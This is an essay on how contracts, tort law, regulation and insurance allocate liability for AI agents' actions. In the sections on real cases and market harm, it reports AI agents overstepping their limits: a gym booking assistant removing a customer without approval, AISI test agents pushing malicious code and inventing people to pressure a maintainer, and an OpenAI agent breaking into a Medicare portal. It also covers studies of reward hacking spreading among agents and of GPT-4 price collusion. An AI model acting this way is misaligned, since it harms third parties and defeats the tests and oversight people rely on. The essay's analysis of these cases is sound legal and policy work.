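In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Becher considered what might change once software can read and explain contracts for consumers. An agent could compare the terms of ten filter shops as easily as their prices and skip any shop that imposes a subscription. If enough agents did so, shops would have a reason to offer better terms.

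Lingwall and Hyde (2025), in *Pure Imagination*, explore a more ambitious possibility, "anti-adhesive" contracting, in which AI would negotiate separate terms with each customer at a cost close to that of a standard form. A household might accept arbitration in exchange for a lower price, while its neighbour paid more and kept the right to sue. They warn of invented facts, manipulation and "meaning chaos". They suggest that tort law may work better than contract law where the parties are far from any real agreement and the meaning of the deal is very uncertain.

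Agents' ability to read terms quickly will help most where sellers compete. An agent can find the arbitration clause in a dominant platform's terms in a second, but it has nothing to offer the platform in exchange for removing the clause. Companies may also be unwilling to negotiate individually, since they use standard terms partly to keep the same rules for everyone. If both sides do bargain, the result may depend on which side has the better agent.

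Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how better agents affect prices. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each, and its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with one another on Slack, exchanging goods that ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

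People with the stronger model did better:

- They completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12.
- A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer.
- Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus.

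People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

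The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and both models are now old. More importantly, the experiment tested prices, not legal terms. Gervais and Nay's simulated software negotiations suggest that agents can bargain over a licence, but neither experiment measured whether a stronger agent gets its user better legal terms. The gap probably extends to legal terms, though, because people who did not notice that they got $38 instead of $65 for a bike are unlikely to notice a worse arbitration clause, which may not affect them until there is a dispute.

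In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman thinks the bigger change from AI will come after people sign, when they use it to dispute what a company has done. Hoffman guesses that companies will respond with vaguer substantive terms and stricter procedures. AI is good at finding arguments against a precise exclusion but has more trouble with a standard such as "reasonable wear and tear", because the answer depends on facts that the company may know better.

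The filter shop might replace a clear 30-day returns policy with returns "at our reasonable discretion", or require customers to submit a photograph of the packaging, on the right form, within 48 hours. AI would help customers meet such deadlines, and Hoffman thinks this may be its largest practical benefit to them. A court might excuse a missed deadline if the company's own conduct made it unfair to enforce it, but the customer would probably need a lawyer to argue this.

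Hoffman also expects companies to respond with AI of their own. The insurer Allstate already uses it to write nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages its claims staff send each day, though people still check them. A well-written legal letter used to suggest that a customer was serious enough to hire a lawyer. Now that anyone can produce one for free, companies will look for signs that take more effort, such as a complaint to a regulator or a small-claims case.

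This prediction is based on news reports and economic reasoning, and Hoffman offers no data on how contracts have changed. It is more plausible than the hope that agents will end take-it-or-leave-it contracts, because it accounts for how companies will respond. Hoffman would therefore spend public money on regulators and simpler small-claims courts, so that companies have reason to take a customer's threat to complain seriously. Hoffman also worries that courts will come to expect every consumer to have AI help, which would leave people without it worse off than they are now.

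## How far can a contract shift or waive liability?

A contract can move most of the financial loss that an AI agent causes from the provider to the customer. It has much less effect on liability for deliberate wrongs and physical injury, or on claims by people who never signed it. Providers use four kinds of clause to limit what they pay, and many standard terms include all four.

### Disclaimers, exclusions, caps and indemnities

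A *disclaimer of warranty* removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to a deal, such as a promise that a product suits its ordinary purpose. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses that build on the Claude models get the service "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". If an agent built on Claude makes a mistake, the business may have no broken promise to sue Anthropic over. In an undated version of its business terms, OpenAI does promise that the service will broadly match its documentation. That promise could help a customer if a documented spending limit fails, but probably not if the agent chooses a bad supplier.

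An *exclusion of indirect loss* rules out certain kinds of damage altogether. Direct loss follows naturally from the failure itself, while indirect loss, such as a big sale that fell through because the stock never came, depends more on the customer's own circumstances. Lawyers dispute the boundary, so contracts often list examples. Anthropic's list includes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. A customer whose agent wiped its sales records could argue that the clause excludes only indirect losses of data, but would have to win that argument before recovering anything.

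A *liability cap* is a limit on what one party can recover from the other. For business customers, Anthropic and OpenAI both set the cap at the previous twelve months' fees. For individuals, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set it at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Those terms also exclude all damages, including direct ones, so the cap is a fallback in case a court refuses to enforce the exclusion.

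Providers also ask customers to indemnify them against claims by outsiders, so if someone sues the provider over what a customer's agent did, the customer has to cover the provider's costs. Under OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, for example, merchants indemnify OpenAI, while OpenAI caps its own liability at $1,000.

Some providers now add clauses specifically about agents. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users of the social network are responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The new terms took effect on 9 October 2026, and X says the change better describes a responsibility that users already had.

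Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* go further by making the customer solely responsible for the agent's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". Grok Bot is an agent for businesses that can browse websites, run code and make phone calls. Under this wording, the buyer of the 100 mugs could still tell the shop that the agent had exceeded its authority, but that argument would not help against the provider. The terms make an exception for harm that the provider directly causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

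A marketplace can also disclaim responsibility for agents that other people made. Under SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms*, the company does not verify third-party bots that users add and is "not responsible for any actions taken by this bot". A user who loses money would have to pursue the bot's creator, who may be harder to find.

### A $250,000 mistake

Suppose a food wholesaler pays $200 a month for a purchasing agent. The agent misreads a calendar and buys $250,000 of fresh fruit, which arrives while the warehouse is closed for a holiday and rots. The contract caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees. Even if the provider was at fault, it owes at most

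12 × $200 = $2,400.

The wholesaler bears the other $247,600, or about 99% of the loss.

The wholesaler could easily recover less. The provider might rely on its warranty disclaimer and pay nothing. It might also argue that the spoiled fruit was an indirect loss. That argument would be stronger if the agent had instead failed to order any fruit and the wholesaler had lost $250,000 in profits. New customers are also in a weaker position, because Anthropic and OpenAI base the cap only on fees the customer has already paid. A wholesaler that had signed up three months before the loss would have a cap of $600.

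Now suppose the agent also emails the wholesaler's customers to tell them, falsely, that a rival has recalled its salads. The rival loses sales and sues. It has no contract with anyone involved, so no cap limits its claim. The agent provider is a startup that rents its model from a larger developer, and the rival sues the developer because it has the most money. Whether the developer should be liable is debatable, but suppose the court awards the rival $100,000. The bill could then move down the contract stack:

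1. The developer pays the rival $100,000.
2. The startup reimburses the developer, because it agreed to indemnify the developer against claims about its app. OpenAI's Business terms contain an indemnity of this kind.
3. The wholesaler reimburses the startup, because the startup's terms make customers cover claims arising from their use of the agent.

The wholesaler has now lost $347,600, plus legal fees. Its contract caps what the startup owes at $2,400, but the cap is unlikely to limit what the wholesaler owes under the indemnity. Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt indemnities from their caps, and a startup that copied their terms would do the same.

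The wording of each indemnity determines whether liability passes to the next party. Anthropic's commercial indemnity is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law. Anthropic might still argue that the false recall notice was "related to" the wholesaler's instructions, since an agent does very little without inputs. An indemnity is also worth nothing if the company that gave it cannot pay.

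OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity for business customers does not cover beta features, or customers who ignored or switched off relevant safety features. The beta exclusion could matter for agents because many of their features are new.

### What providers' terms have in common

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines how the terms of AI coding tools assign responsibility. It covers 14 documents from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. Treude started with a published survey of 90 coding assistants, checked it against industry lists, and selected tools whose terms were public. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses into four categories: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegation to the tool. They discussed unclear clauses until they agreed.

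Across the nine providers, users consistently get or keep rights in the code and are responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Providers differed more on who pays when an outsider sues. Replit and Cursor require broad indemnities from users, and JetBrains' indemnity extends to claims about the tool's outputs. OpenAI gives business customers some conditional protection. Treude concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. That arrangement made sense when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer accepted it, but it is harder to defend when an agent plans, writes and deploys a change while the programmer is away.

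The sample is small and consists of public terms, so it leaves out contracts that large companies negotiated. Some of the documents, including a 2023 AWS service agreement, predate today's agents. A study of contract wording cannot show how often providers enforce these clauses or how courts treat them.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found much the same allocation in the terms of consumer chatbots. It analysed 21 documents covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek, as they stood on 6 November 2025. For each service, two annotators answered 59 questions about the terms and resolved differences with an adjudicator's help. All six services made users liable for both what they typed and what the model produced. None accepted liability for either, and none explained how users could control the outputs.

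### Where the law refuses to enforce a waiver

Since 1872, section 1668 of California's Civil Code has voided contracts that exempt a person from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another person or their property, or for violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a sauce company accused its manufacturer of offering a copy of its barbecue sauce to the supermarket chain that sold the original. Their contract excluded damages for lost profits, but the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 also applies to clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. Companies may still limit what they owe for simply breaking a contract.

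If the startup's staff had deliberately spread the recall rumour, section 1668 would defeat any cap that protected them. That result is less clear if an agent made up the rumour by itself, because the section concerns a party's own fraud, and a false statement from a language model does not show that anyone at the startup meant to deceive.

Many places also refuse to enforce waivers of liability for *gross negligence*, which California courts describe as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. California's highest court applied this rule in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a girl drowned at a city-run summer camp. New York's highest court has held that a company cannot escape liability for gross negligence by capping damages at a nominal sum. In Germany, standard terms cannot exclude liability to consumers for gross negligence, and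 courts largely apply the same rule between businesses.

The wholesaler would therefore want to know what the startup knew about its agent. Misreading one calendar looks like an ordinary mistake. If other customers had reported the same fault for weeks and the startup kept the agent running without a warning, the wholesaler could reasonably argue that the startup was grossly negligent. OpenAI's Business terms and Cursor's terms already exempt gross negligence from their limits on liability. Anthropic's commercial cap has no such exception but applies only as far as the law permits.

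Liability for ordinary negligence is easier to waive, especially between businesses. California courts make an exception for services that the public needs and cannot bargain over. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's highest court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign. An AI purchasing agent is unlikely to qualify for this exception at present, because a wholesaler can still buy fruit by phone.

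Consumers have protections beyond UETA's error-correction rule. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* raises the possibility that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user is unconscionable. In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital services entitles consumers to a service that performs as they can reasonably expect. A company can offer less only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and gets separate consent to it, so a general "as is" clause is not enough. But the directive's remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. Whether the provider must also compensate the consumer for a bad purchase depends on national law.

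Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are probably unfair under EU consumer law because they give users duties that users have no practical way to fulfil. This is a good argument against making consumers liable for everything a model produces, but a weaker one against a clause that makes users responsible for instructions they wrote themselves.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

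The strongest European limit on waivers is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Under article 15, no contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person.

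Suppose a defective shopping agent ignores a recorded allergy and orders a snack containing peanuts, which makes a child seriously ill. The family would have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume whichever of them the family has shown to be likely, though the company can rebut that presumption. A $100 liability cap in the agent's terms would not limit the claim. The company could still seek to reduce its liability if the parents were partly at fault, for example by entering the allergy incorrectly.

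The family could sue the company that sells the agent under its own name, even if that company rents the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this point for businesses that resell agents under their own brand. The model's developer might also be liable as the maker of a defective component. Article 15 protects only the injured person, so the two companies can still agree on an indemnity that sets which of them finally pays. The Directive also lets a small software maker obtain a waiver from the manufacturer that builds its component into a product.

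The Directive does not cover every loss. Compensation is available for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that someone uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Financial losses count only if they result from one of these, such as wages a parent loses while caring for the sick child. The Directive leaves out *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money without any injury or damage to property or data. Someone could therefore claim under the Directive if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not if it spent $5,000 on the wrong holiday. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent, and the Directive would not prevent that if the client had only lost money.

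The wholesaler couldn't claim under the Directive either, because only natural persons can claim and the fruit was business property. The Directive also doesn't cover products already on the market when it starts to apply, although a later update that substantially changes an agent may count as a new product. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. European lawmakers now disagree about whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, customers who lose only money depend mainly on national law and their contracts.

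### Two American responses

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

In the salad case, AB 316 would apply to the developer, the startup and the wholesaler. None of them could blame the agent, but each could still blame the others. The law also doesn't change contracts, so the $2,400 cap would remain, as would the indemnities that make the wholesaler pay. It is more useful to the rival, which signed no contract and could otherwise face three companies all blaming the software.

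The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for harm the systems cause. It would also restrict contract terms that waive rights under the Act or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Judges would have to decide which limits are unreasonable, for example whether a cap of twelve months' fees is acceptable when a customer pays $200 a month and trusts the agent with $250,000. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

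### Should the customer bear the loss?

The main argument for waivers is that they keep prices down. Suppose that each month the agent causes one customer in 10,000 to lose $250,000. A provider that covered those losses in full would have to charge every customer an extra $25 a month. At one in 1,000, the surcharge would be $250, more than the subscription. A household that uses the agent to buy water filters would pay the same surcharge as a wholesaler that lets it spend large sums on fruit. With a cap on liability, the household pays less, and the wholesaler can decide how much to risk.

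This argument is reasonable because the provider may not know what its customers have at stake. The wholesaler chose the agent's budget and could have required a person to approve any order above $10,000. But neither Treude nor Pandit and colleagues measured prices, so their studies cannot show how much of the saving reaches customers. Standard contracts also have such similar terms that a customer who wanted to pay more for better protection would have trouble finding one that offered it.

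Another argument is that whoever controls how the agent is used should bear the risk. Economists who study law similarly ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the customer if the agent's budget was too large, and the developer or agent provider if the model was faulty. Pandit and colleagues note that a chatbot's answer depends on the user's words, on hidden instructions from the provider, and on a model that only the provider controls. The providers they studied can also change the service without notice, so even an agent that a customer tested carefully may later behave differently.

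*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides responsibility along a chain of software. It treats the agent as a stand-in for its designer's intentions, and expects it to shield the user from harm and reject false results from its tools. The user is still responsible for choosing to rely on the whole chain. Terms of service then transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. This is fairer than making the user responsible for everything, but provider and user would often disagree about what counts as a serious bug.

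Cursor's terms put more responsibility on the customer, who must set permissions and spending limits and review important actions. Cursor supplies approval and automated-review controls, but the terms describe these as "aids only" and say Cursor is not liable for actions they fail to prevent. This is sensible if the customer never turned a control on, but less so if the software ignored a control that was on, because the customer had already taken the obvious precaution and only Cursor could have fixed the fault.

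A low cap also gives the provider less reason to fix such a fault. Suppose the repair costs $50,000 and would save ten customers $250,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. With a cap of $2,400 per customer, the provider would owe at most $24,000 if it did nothing, so liability alone would not justify the repair. Bad publicity might, if the customers found out that they had all lost money for the same reason.

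A better contract would divide losses according to who controlled their cause. The wholesaler would bear the loss if it gave the agent too large a budget, and the provider would accept a much higher liability cap for failures of its own spending controls. The provider would probably charge more for this, but not as much more as it would for covering every loss. To recover losses under the higher cap, the wholesaler would have to show that the controls had failed, so it would also need the right to see the provider's logs.

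## What protects people who signed nothing?

People who signed nothing get little protection from contracts. They depend mostly on tort law, regulators, and whether the company behind the agent can pay. The food wholesaler's rival, for instance, could sue over the false recall notice even though it had no contract, but it could collect damages only if the defendant had money.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside a deal. Two parties can both gain from a deal that does more harm than good overall, because someone else bears the loss.

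### A $6 safeguard

Suppose an online shop hires an agent to collect prices from hundreds of small websites. The job is worth $10 to the shop and the agent provider together. The agent has a 1% chance of overloading one of the sites, which would cost the site's owner $5,000. A $6 test run would cut that chance to 0.01%.

Without the test, each job costs site owners an average of

1% × $5,000 = $50.

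With the test, the average is 50 cents. Spending $6 to prevent $49.50 of harm is plainly worthwhile, but the shop and the provider will compare only what they themselves gain and lose:

| | Skip the test | Pay for the test |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 | $10 − $6 = $4 |
| Full liability | $10 − $50 = −$40 | $4 − $0.50 = $3.50 |
| Liable, but with only $100 to lose | $10 − $1 = $9 | $4 − $0.01 = $3.99 |

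With no liability, the test is just an expense, so they skip it. With full liability, they pay for the test and still make $3.50 on average. In the last row, they run the job through a company that owns only $100, and a court cannot collect more than that. The company's average loss without the test is $1, so it skips the test.

The test would pay for itself only if the company had at least about $606 at stake, since (1% − 0.01%) × $606 is roughly $6. Even then, a site owner who lost $5,000 would recover only about an eighth of it. In this example, making a company careful takes much less money than compensating the people it harms.

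### What a contract could have done in three real cases

The mildest case, which ABC News reported in August 2026, involved a user's AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to the Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026). The user had not explicitly approved the removal.

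The displaced customer had no contract with the assistant's user or provider, but presumably had one with the gym. The gym could restore the customer's place and suspend the user under its own terms. A marketplace operator can help in the same way when the victim and the agent's principal are both its customers.

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

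The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. It warns that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. It adds that the test conditions differ from public release, and that it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

The agents did most of this on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. The platform contract therefore gave GitHub grounds to clean up. But it probably gave the maintainer no claim against AISI for the wasted time, and it did not protect people who might later have installed the code without a GitHub account.

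A contract between AISI and the model developers could have better protected those people by requiring tighter limits on internet access. Such a requirement protects everyone on the internet without naming anyone. But AISI and the developers would have needed to foresee the danger, and AISI says it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved.

In the third case, on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI was running it for itself, so no customer, merchant or marketplace could impose contract terms.

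The most useful promise would have been prompt notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. By then, 83 days had passed since the breach. OpenAI sent the notice to an email address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

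Even if the portal had terms requiring visitors to report security problems, those terms would have given rights to the agency, not to patients whose records a similar agent might reach next time. Australia's response relies on public law instead. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

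OpenAI has since announced a framework for disclosing such incidents, but it is voluntary. After a different OpenAI incident, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events of that kind.

### Harm that spreads through a market

Some harm doesn't come from any single deal. Suppose an agent that sells coding work on a marketplace finds a way to pass buyers' automatic checks without solving the problem. If other agents copy it, buyers get worse software and honest sellers lose work to cheaters who charge less.

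*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how easily such cheating spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while cheating agents broke the instructions by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

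Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions and whether each was accepted. About 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

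Punishing the first cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. If agents in a marketplace behave similarly, suspending a seller may do little to stop others that have already seen its method from copying it.

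Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept overall cheating at 12%. But in a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated when a warning accompanied a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

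A marketplace operator is better placed to act on this than any buyer, because it controls what agents see. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and an operator could write that into its platform contract. A buyer's contract with one provider can penalise that provider's agent, but not others who learn from that agent.

The experiments used programming tasks, most of them run on a single OpenAI model, and the effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, every agent followed the rule when it moved on to a second problem. Sellers' agents may also see less of one another's work than the teammates in Vaid's study did. The results are a good reason to test agents in groups before letting them trade, but they cannot show how often cheating would spread in a real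 market.

Agents can also harm buyers by keeping prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They soon charged more than competition would normally allow, partly because they avoided price wars. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and real markets have more sellers and more ways for new sellers to undercut existing ones.

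*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which trading agents developed pump-and-dump strategies that no human had asked for, pushing up a price and then selling to latecomers.

Contracts give customers particularly little protection against high prices. A customer who pays $14 for a mug that would cost $12 in a competitive market has a contract with the shop, but it sets the price at $14 and includes no promise about competition. The sellers gain from the higher price, and so does a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale. US antitrust law bans price-fixing agreements whatever the sellers' contracts say, but two agents that merely react to each other's prices may never make one.

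### Registered companies run by AI

A victim also has to work out whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household that asks its AI assistant for faster internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and at some point the group starts using neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others accepts responsibility.

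Arbel and colleagues expect a market for verified agents to develop, since businesses will want to know whom they are dealing with. They identify four limits to what private ordering can achieve:

- **Strangers.** A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check who was behind it.
- **Deception.** An agent may present false credentials.
- **Complicity.** Buyers and sellers of illegal goods may both prefer to stay anonymous.
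- **Wilful blindness.** Checks cost money and can lose sales, and a business that never checks can say it did not know.

An operator can reduce deception and wilful blindness by checking everyone who joins its marketplace, but it can do little for people who signed nothing, to whom protection matters most.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The system would work roughly like this:

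1. A person registers the A-corp, and a public registry records its owner and a public key, which others can use to check its digital signature.
2. The agent running the A-corp signs each legally significant action. It can give other agents narrower permissions, such as buying goods up to a set price until a set date.
3. Whoever deals with the agent checks the signature and the permission against the registry. A purchase outside the permission fails, much as a card payment fails above its limit.
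4. If something goes wrong, the victim can sue the A-corp and trace it to its owner.

This would have helped the buyer of the 100 mugs. If the registry had shown a $50 limit, the shop could not have claimed that a $1,200 order looked authorised.

The A-corp is also meant to give agents something to lose. Kolt doubted that money would motivate an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent does not have to value money for its own sake, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. A capable agent would therefore avoid conduct that could cost its A-corp those resources. This is plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years, but less so for one that finishes its task in ten minutes, long before any court could take its assets. The argument rests on economic reasoning, and nobody has yet tried such a company.

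Arbel and colleagues would by default limit owners' liability to what they have put into the A-corp, as with ordinary companies. This encourages people to register, but an A-corp with only $100 would skip the $6 test, like the company in the price-collecting example. Arbel and colleagues would accept stronger owner liability if experience showed a need for it. Requiring a minimum deposit would be simpler, since a victim would not have to persuade a court to make the owners pay.

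They think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register and require businesses to check them. An agent breaking into a portal would still be unlikely to present its credentials, so registration would make honest mistakes much easier to trace than hidden ones.

### Promises to people nobody can name

One reply from supporters of private ordering is that a contract can give rights to people who did not sign it. US law calls such a person an *intended beneficiary*. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a contract identify the person by name, class or description, and the person need not exist when the parties sign.

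The shop and the agent provider could therefore promise to compensate "the owner of any website that the agent disables", which would cover owners they could not have named in advance. But they have little reason to do so, because the promise would cut their average gain from $10 to $3.50, even if they responded sensibly by paying for the test. Commercial contracts often do the opposite and deny outsiders any rights.

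A marketplace operator could require all its sellers to make this promise, perhaps to protect its own reputation. The operator would also need to publish the clause, because a website owner in another country would otherwise never learn of it. Even then, the owner could collect only as much as the seller was able to pay.

Companies can also pass duties down a chain of contracts. A model developer could require each agent provider to limit how often its agents contact a website, and the provider could impose the same limit on its customers. Every website would benefit, including those created later. This approach works even when nobody can identify the victims, because the duty governs the agent's behaviour regardless of who might be hurt.

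Enforcement is the weak point because normally only the next company up the chain can enforce the limit, and that company may not want to lose a paying customer over a stranger's website. The chain also has gaps. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may have no provider watching them, and OpenAI's internal agent had no customer or outside developer above it.

### Insurance that may exclude the agent

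Liability insurance works well when nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A car insurer, for example, does not need to know whom a driver will hit. In the price-collecting example, an insurer covering the whole risk would have to charge at least $50 per job without the test and 50 cents with it, before its own costs. Nobody would pay $50 to insure a $10 job, so the shop and the provider would buy the test.

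This works only if the insurer can tell who runs the test. If it charges everyone the same premium, a company that skips the test saves $6 and pays no more for insurance. The policy limit also has to be high enough to cover the harm, and the law has to make the insured company liable, because liability insurance normally pays only what the company legally owes.

Insurers are now excluding AI from many of the policies that would otherwise pay claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Lucas warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked their cover.

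*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the warning, because Kenneally's company sells evidence that helps insurers price AI risk.

Some losses involving an agent may still be insured, because exclusions differ. One written for AI-generated content, for example, may not apply to an agent that deletes a stranger's files. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. If a delivery driver injures a cyclist on a route that an agent planned, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI, while the driver's employer would call it an ordinary road accident. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create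 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurance policies are changing as well. Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes how agents have raised new questions. An obvious difficulty is that a company's own agent can do the same damage as a hacker without breaking in.

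Specialist insurance may fill part of the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor all a company's agents, block bad actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). An insurer that monitors the agents could tell which companies skipped the test and charge them more. But $10 million would cover only a small share of the losses if one fault affected thousands of customers at once.

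The exclusions matter more to outsiders than to customers. A customer can check a provider's insurance before signing and go elsewhere if it excludes AI, but the website owner finds out only after the damage. A marketplace that requires insurance should therefore check that the policy expressly covers what agents do, since a general certificate of insurance may no longer be good evidence that it does.

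### A fund for victims

A *compensation fund* can pay even when nobody knows which agent caused the harm. A marketplace could finance one with a small charge on every transaction. If all sellers ran the $6 test, a charge of 50 cents a job would cover the average loss.

But sellers would share the cost of one another's carelessness. In a fund with 10,000 equal contributors, a seller that skipped the test would save $6 and add $49.50 to the expected claims, but it would pay only about half a cent of that increase. The fund would need to inspect sellers, charge careless ones more, or recover its payments from whoever was at fault.

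Britain has had a fund like this for road accidents since 1946, when motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau under an agreement with the government. It pays people injured by uninsured drivers and, under later agreements, by drivers nobody can trace. The victims had not signed the agreement, so the Bureau could have argued that privity prevented them from enforcing it, but in practice it chose not to. The law now requires motor insurers to belong, which stops an insurer from undercutting the others by staying out.

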